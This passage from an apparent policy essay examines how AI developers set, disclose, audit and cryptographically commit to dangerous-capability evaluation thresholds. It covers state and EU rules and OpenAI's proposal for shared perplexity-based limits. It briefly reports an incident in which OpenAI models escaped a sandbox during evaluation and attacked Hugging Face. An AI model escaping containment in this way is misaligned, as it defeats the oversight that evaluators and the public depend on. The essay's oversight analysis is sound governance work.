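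Publishing the threshold before the test lets outsiders check the most. They can save a copy of the page and later compare its figure with the one in the system card. If the company also published what it would do above the threshold, they can look for evidence that it did so. They still have to trust the score the company reports, and they can't rule out that staff tried the test before choosing the threshold. A company can make this less likely by publishing the next model's threshold in the current model's system card, when the next model may not exist yet.

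A company that waits until the system card to disclose a threshold gives readers less information, because they can't tell when it chose the threshold. But disclosing it there takes almost no extra work, because the company is already writing the document, and it avoids telling staff or the model in advance which figure to stay below. Disclosure in the system card is a reasonable minimum for any threshold that doesn't contain dangerous information.

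### Telling a regulator and not the public

The European Union relies most heavily on confidential disclosure. Under its Code of Practice, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and later a report on each model. The company has to publish summaries only as far as the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive material from them. The public therefore can't tell whether a particular framework contains any test scores.

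ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a company in California may redact the framework it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 also requires the company to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

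These rules would suit evaluation thresholds well. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it restricts access to any model scoring above a certain level on a hacking test, but blacks out the level. Readers would know that a threshold exists, and the attorney general could later ask for it. But a company that never mentions the threshold has nothing to redact, justify or keep under these rules, so leaving it out is easier. Readers could learn more from a heavily redacted framework than from a vague one with no redactions, although ZwillGen warns companies that too many redactions may undercut their disclosures.

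The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have required companies to give state officials unredacted copies of their safety protocols on request. Officials could then have read a threshold redacted from the public version without waiting for something to go wrong, but they couldn't have found one that the company never wrote down.

What a regulator learns also depends on when a reporting duty begins. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to a state office, not to the public, and this duty didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Companies also set and apply evaluation thresholds before release, so a duty to report them would have to start then. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California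 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to have developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request, as reported, did not mention thresholds.

A confidential arrangement can leave the public with no information. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework under which companies give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the test results or say who had taken part.

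Secret standards can also frustrate the companies. Before the White House finished its framework, Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Ball is a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, and he was writing in a personal capacity. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't help a company that hides its own evaluation threshold, because that company knows the figure.

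A regulator could keep a sensitive threshold confidential and still publish when it received the threshold, whether the model exceeded it, and whether the company responded as it had promised.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

An auditor with enough access can check more than an official who only receives documents, for example by reading internal messages, inspecting the dates on files and interviewing the people who ran a test. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company, but warn about cost, damage to the company's reputation, and the security risk of showing outsiders confidential information.

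Homewood and colleagues set out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who conducts the review, what evidence the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, and what the company discloses afterwards. For evaluation thresholds, even a modest review could be valuable if the reviewer saw the original records and publicly reported whether the company had set each threshold before the test.

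Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits. According to the National Law Review, large developers will need outside audits of their compliance with their own frameworks from 1 January 2028. They will publish a redacted summary and send the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An annual audit may come months after the company has released a model, so it's better at finding violations than at preventing them. If the framework doesn't cover evaluation thresholds, the auditor also has little to compare the company's conduct against.

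Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a problem earlier. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Tribune later reported that he had supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems to assess their safety (*Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

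An embedded evaluator could see the threshold before the test and watch what staff did with the result, so nobody would have to reconstruct the order of events from old files. This works only if the company gives the evaluator access to its decisions as well as its models. The evaluator would also need permission to publish disagreements. Otherwise the public would not know whether the evaluator had objected to anything.

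The White House accord of September 2026 also includes external auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the signatories didn't name any or set technical standards for what they should test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the wording, in which the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" introduce the controls. An auditor couldn't show that a company had broken a promise like that.

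People disagree about who should choose the auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting each company choose its own without a government licence, which it says avoids the usual problems of licensing and leaves room to adapt. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to accept weak explanations. California has begun to address this with two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

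Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid because relatively few people have the necessary skills, and they change employers. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and the other contributors disclose that one of them has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of their advisers to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report. But a law on audits should probably require the same kind of disclosure, and perhaps a waiting period before auditors can take jobs at a company they have just reviewed.

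Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would further reduce the companies' control. The state would set baseline standards for every company and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If those standards included test scores, companies and the public would both know the threshold in advance, but the state would have to replace outdated tests quickly, which legislatures and agencies often find difficult.

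### Committing to a threshold without revealing it

A company can keep its threshold private during testing and still prove later that it didn't change the figure. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left on public display. The company makes the commitment with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of almost any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

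For the hacking test with 40 simulated break-ins and a threshold of 20, the company would go through these steps:

1. Staff write down the threshold and a description of the test, including its version, the number of tasks, and the rules for scoring them.
2. A computer generates a long random string, and staff add it to the end of the record.
3. They run the whole record through the hash function and publish the result somewhere they can't alter later, such as a registry that another organization runs.
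4. They test the model, which completes 23 of the 40 break-ins.
5. They publish the original record and the random string. Anyone can run these through the same function and check that the result matches the hash in the registry.

If the company replaced 20 with 24 after seeing the result, the new record would produce a different hash and outsiders would notice.

The random string prevents people from guessing the threshold early. This test has only 41 possible thresholds, from 0 to 40. Without the string, someone who knew the rest of the wording could hash all 41 versions and see which one matched. A random string of 256 bits has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

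The company can also prove that it didn't change the tasks, without publishing them, by making a second hash from the test files and a separate random string and including that hash in the description. When it reveals the threshold, it can show the files to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the hashes match. Everyone else can check the threshold without seeing an exploit or a dangerous biology question.

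A commitment proves that the record existed when the company published the hash. It doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the test, that the reported score is true, or that the threshold is sensible. For example, a company could commit to a threshold of 39 out of 40 and reveal it after the model completed 38, which falls below the threshold.

A dishonest company could also commit to several thresholds for the same test. It might publish a separate hash for each of the thresholds 16, 20, 24 and 28, then reveal only the 24 after the model completed 23 tasks. The registry can make this harder by numbering every hash and requiring the company to reveal all of them by a fixed date. Outsiders would then see the other three thresholds, or at least that the company had refused to reveal them.

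Even this can't show that the company reported every test, because it could run a sixth hacking test without publishing a hash for it. To find that test, an auditor would need the company's internal records of which evaluations it ran. Commitments therefore work best as an addition to audits. They take so little effort that a company that wants to delay disclosure has little practical reason not to use them.

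### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Companies could also agree on common thresholds instead of each setting its own. OpenAI suggested this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They published it on 30 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI proposes limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people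 can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

Shared thresholds would help the most cautious companies. A company that sets itself a low warning level may delay a release while its competitors go ahead, and OpenAI argues that common standards would prevent this disadvantage. It cites its own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

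But OpenAI doesn't propose a threshold. It gives no perplexity figure or date, and doesn't say who would judge a developer's safeguards or what would happen to a developer that went ahead without them. Pachocki's essay eight days earlier had similar gaps. He offered a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning as one example of a safety milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify how anyone would measure or verify that milestone. Altman called the November proposal a high-level idea and said that the details would matter a lot. It's too early to fault OpenAI for not having a complete standard, but nobody could be held to the proposal as it stands.

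Checking compliance would also be difficult, because outsiders can't reproduce figures OpenAI measured on its own code. A public testing institute could try to solve this by keeping its own secret collection of text and measuring every developer's models on it. It would have to calculate the results per byte of text. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently, so figures per token aren't comparable between developers. Mowshowitz reports a concern that this problem may affect even OpenAI's own chart, since the company changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

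Perplexity could also miss important progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

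Choosing a safety margin for such a limit would also be hard. Pachocki says that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and that smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses he acknowledged. A margin of 0.02 might therefore be large enough for one generation of models and much too small for the next.

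### A minimum record for each threshold

California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which Ziosi lists among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A company could meet a fairly modest standard by keeping six pieces of information about each evaluation threshold. For the hacking test with 40 tasks, the record might look like this:

- The threshold is 20 completed break-ins, counted on the first full run of version 3 of the test.
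- The company set it on 1 March, before it started testing the model.
- The margin is 8 tasks. The company thinks that a model completing 28 could be dangerous. It tests every three months and expects models to improve by about 2 tasks a month, which accounts for 6 of the 8. The other 2 allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out.
- Only the internal safety group may change the threshold. Once testing has started, it also needs approval from a board committee.
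- A log lists every change, with the old and new figures, the date, the reason, and whether anyone involved had already seen a result.
- If a model reaches the threshold, the company will not release it until the safety group has written a review. Unless the review shows that the score is misleading, the company will add the safeguards for the next capability level.

Before the test, the company should finish this record and publish either the record or a hash of it. It should publish the full record no later than the system card, and give the test contents only to an auditor or regulator. If the threshold is too dangerous to publish, for instance because it lists skills needed for a biological weapon, the company can redact that entry and publish the other five.

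Companies would object that such a record gives prosecutors and journalists figures to use against them. They might respond by setting higher thresholds or running fewer tests. The margin makes higher thresholds easier to spot, because a company with a threshold of 27 would have to explain why it left room for only one more task, but it doesn't help if companies run fewer tests. A law could require at least one test for each capability threshold, but regulators would then have to decide which tests are good enough.

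The margin is also the entry most likely to convey false precision. Nobody knows that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 28 simulated break-ins, and a company might invent a figure to fill the space. It would be better to allow a range, or a plain statement that the company can't estimate the danger level. Readers would learn from such a statement how little the company could conclude from a score of 19.

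Another objection is that a fixed consequence might force a bad decision. OpenAI says that interpreting shared standards will inevitably require some judgment, and the same is true of a company's own tests. The example above leaves room for judgment by requiring a review and letting the safety group conclude that the score is misleading. The weakness of this approach is that a company could explain away every warning, although it would have to put its explanation in writing, and an auditor could compare it with the explanations for earlier models.

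Keeping these records would take time, especially for a company that runs dozens of tests on every version of a model. The requirement could apply only to tests the company uses to justify releasing a model without stronger safeguards. Researchers could then try new tests without filling in a form each time. The company would have to decide beforehand which tests count, because it might otherwise label a test experimental after seeing an unfavorable result.
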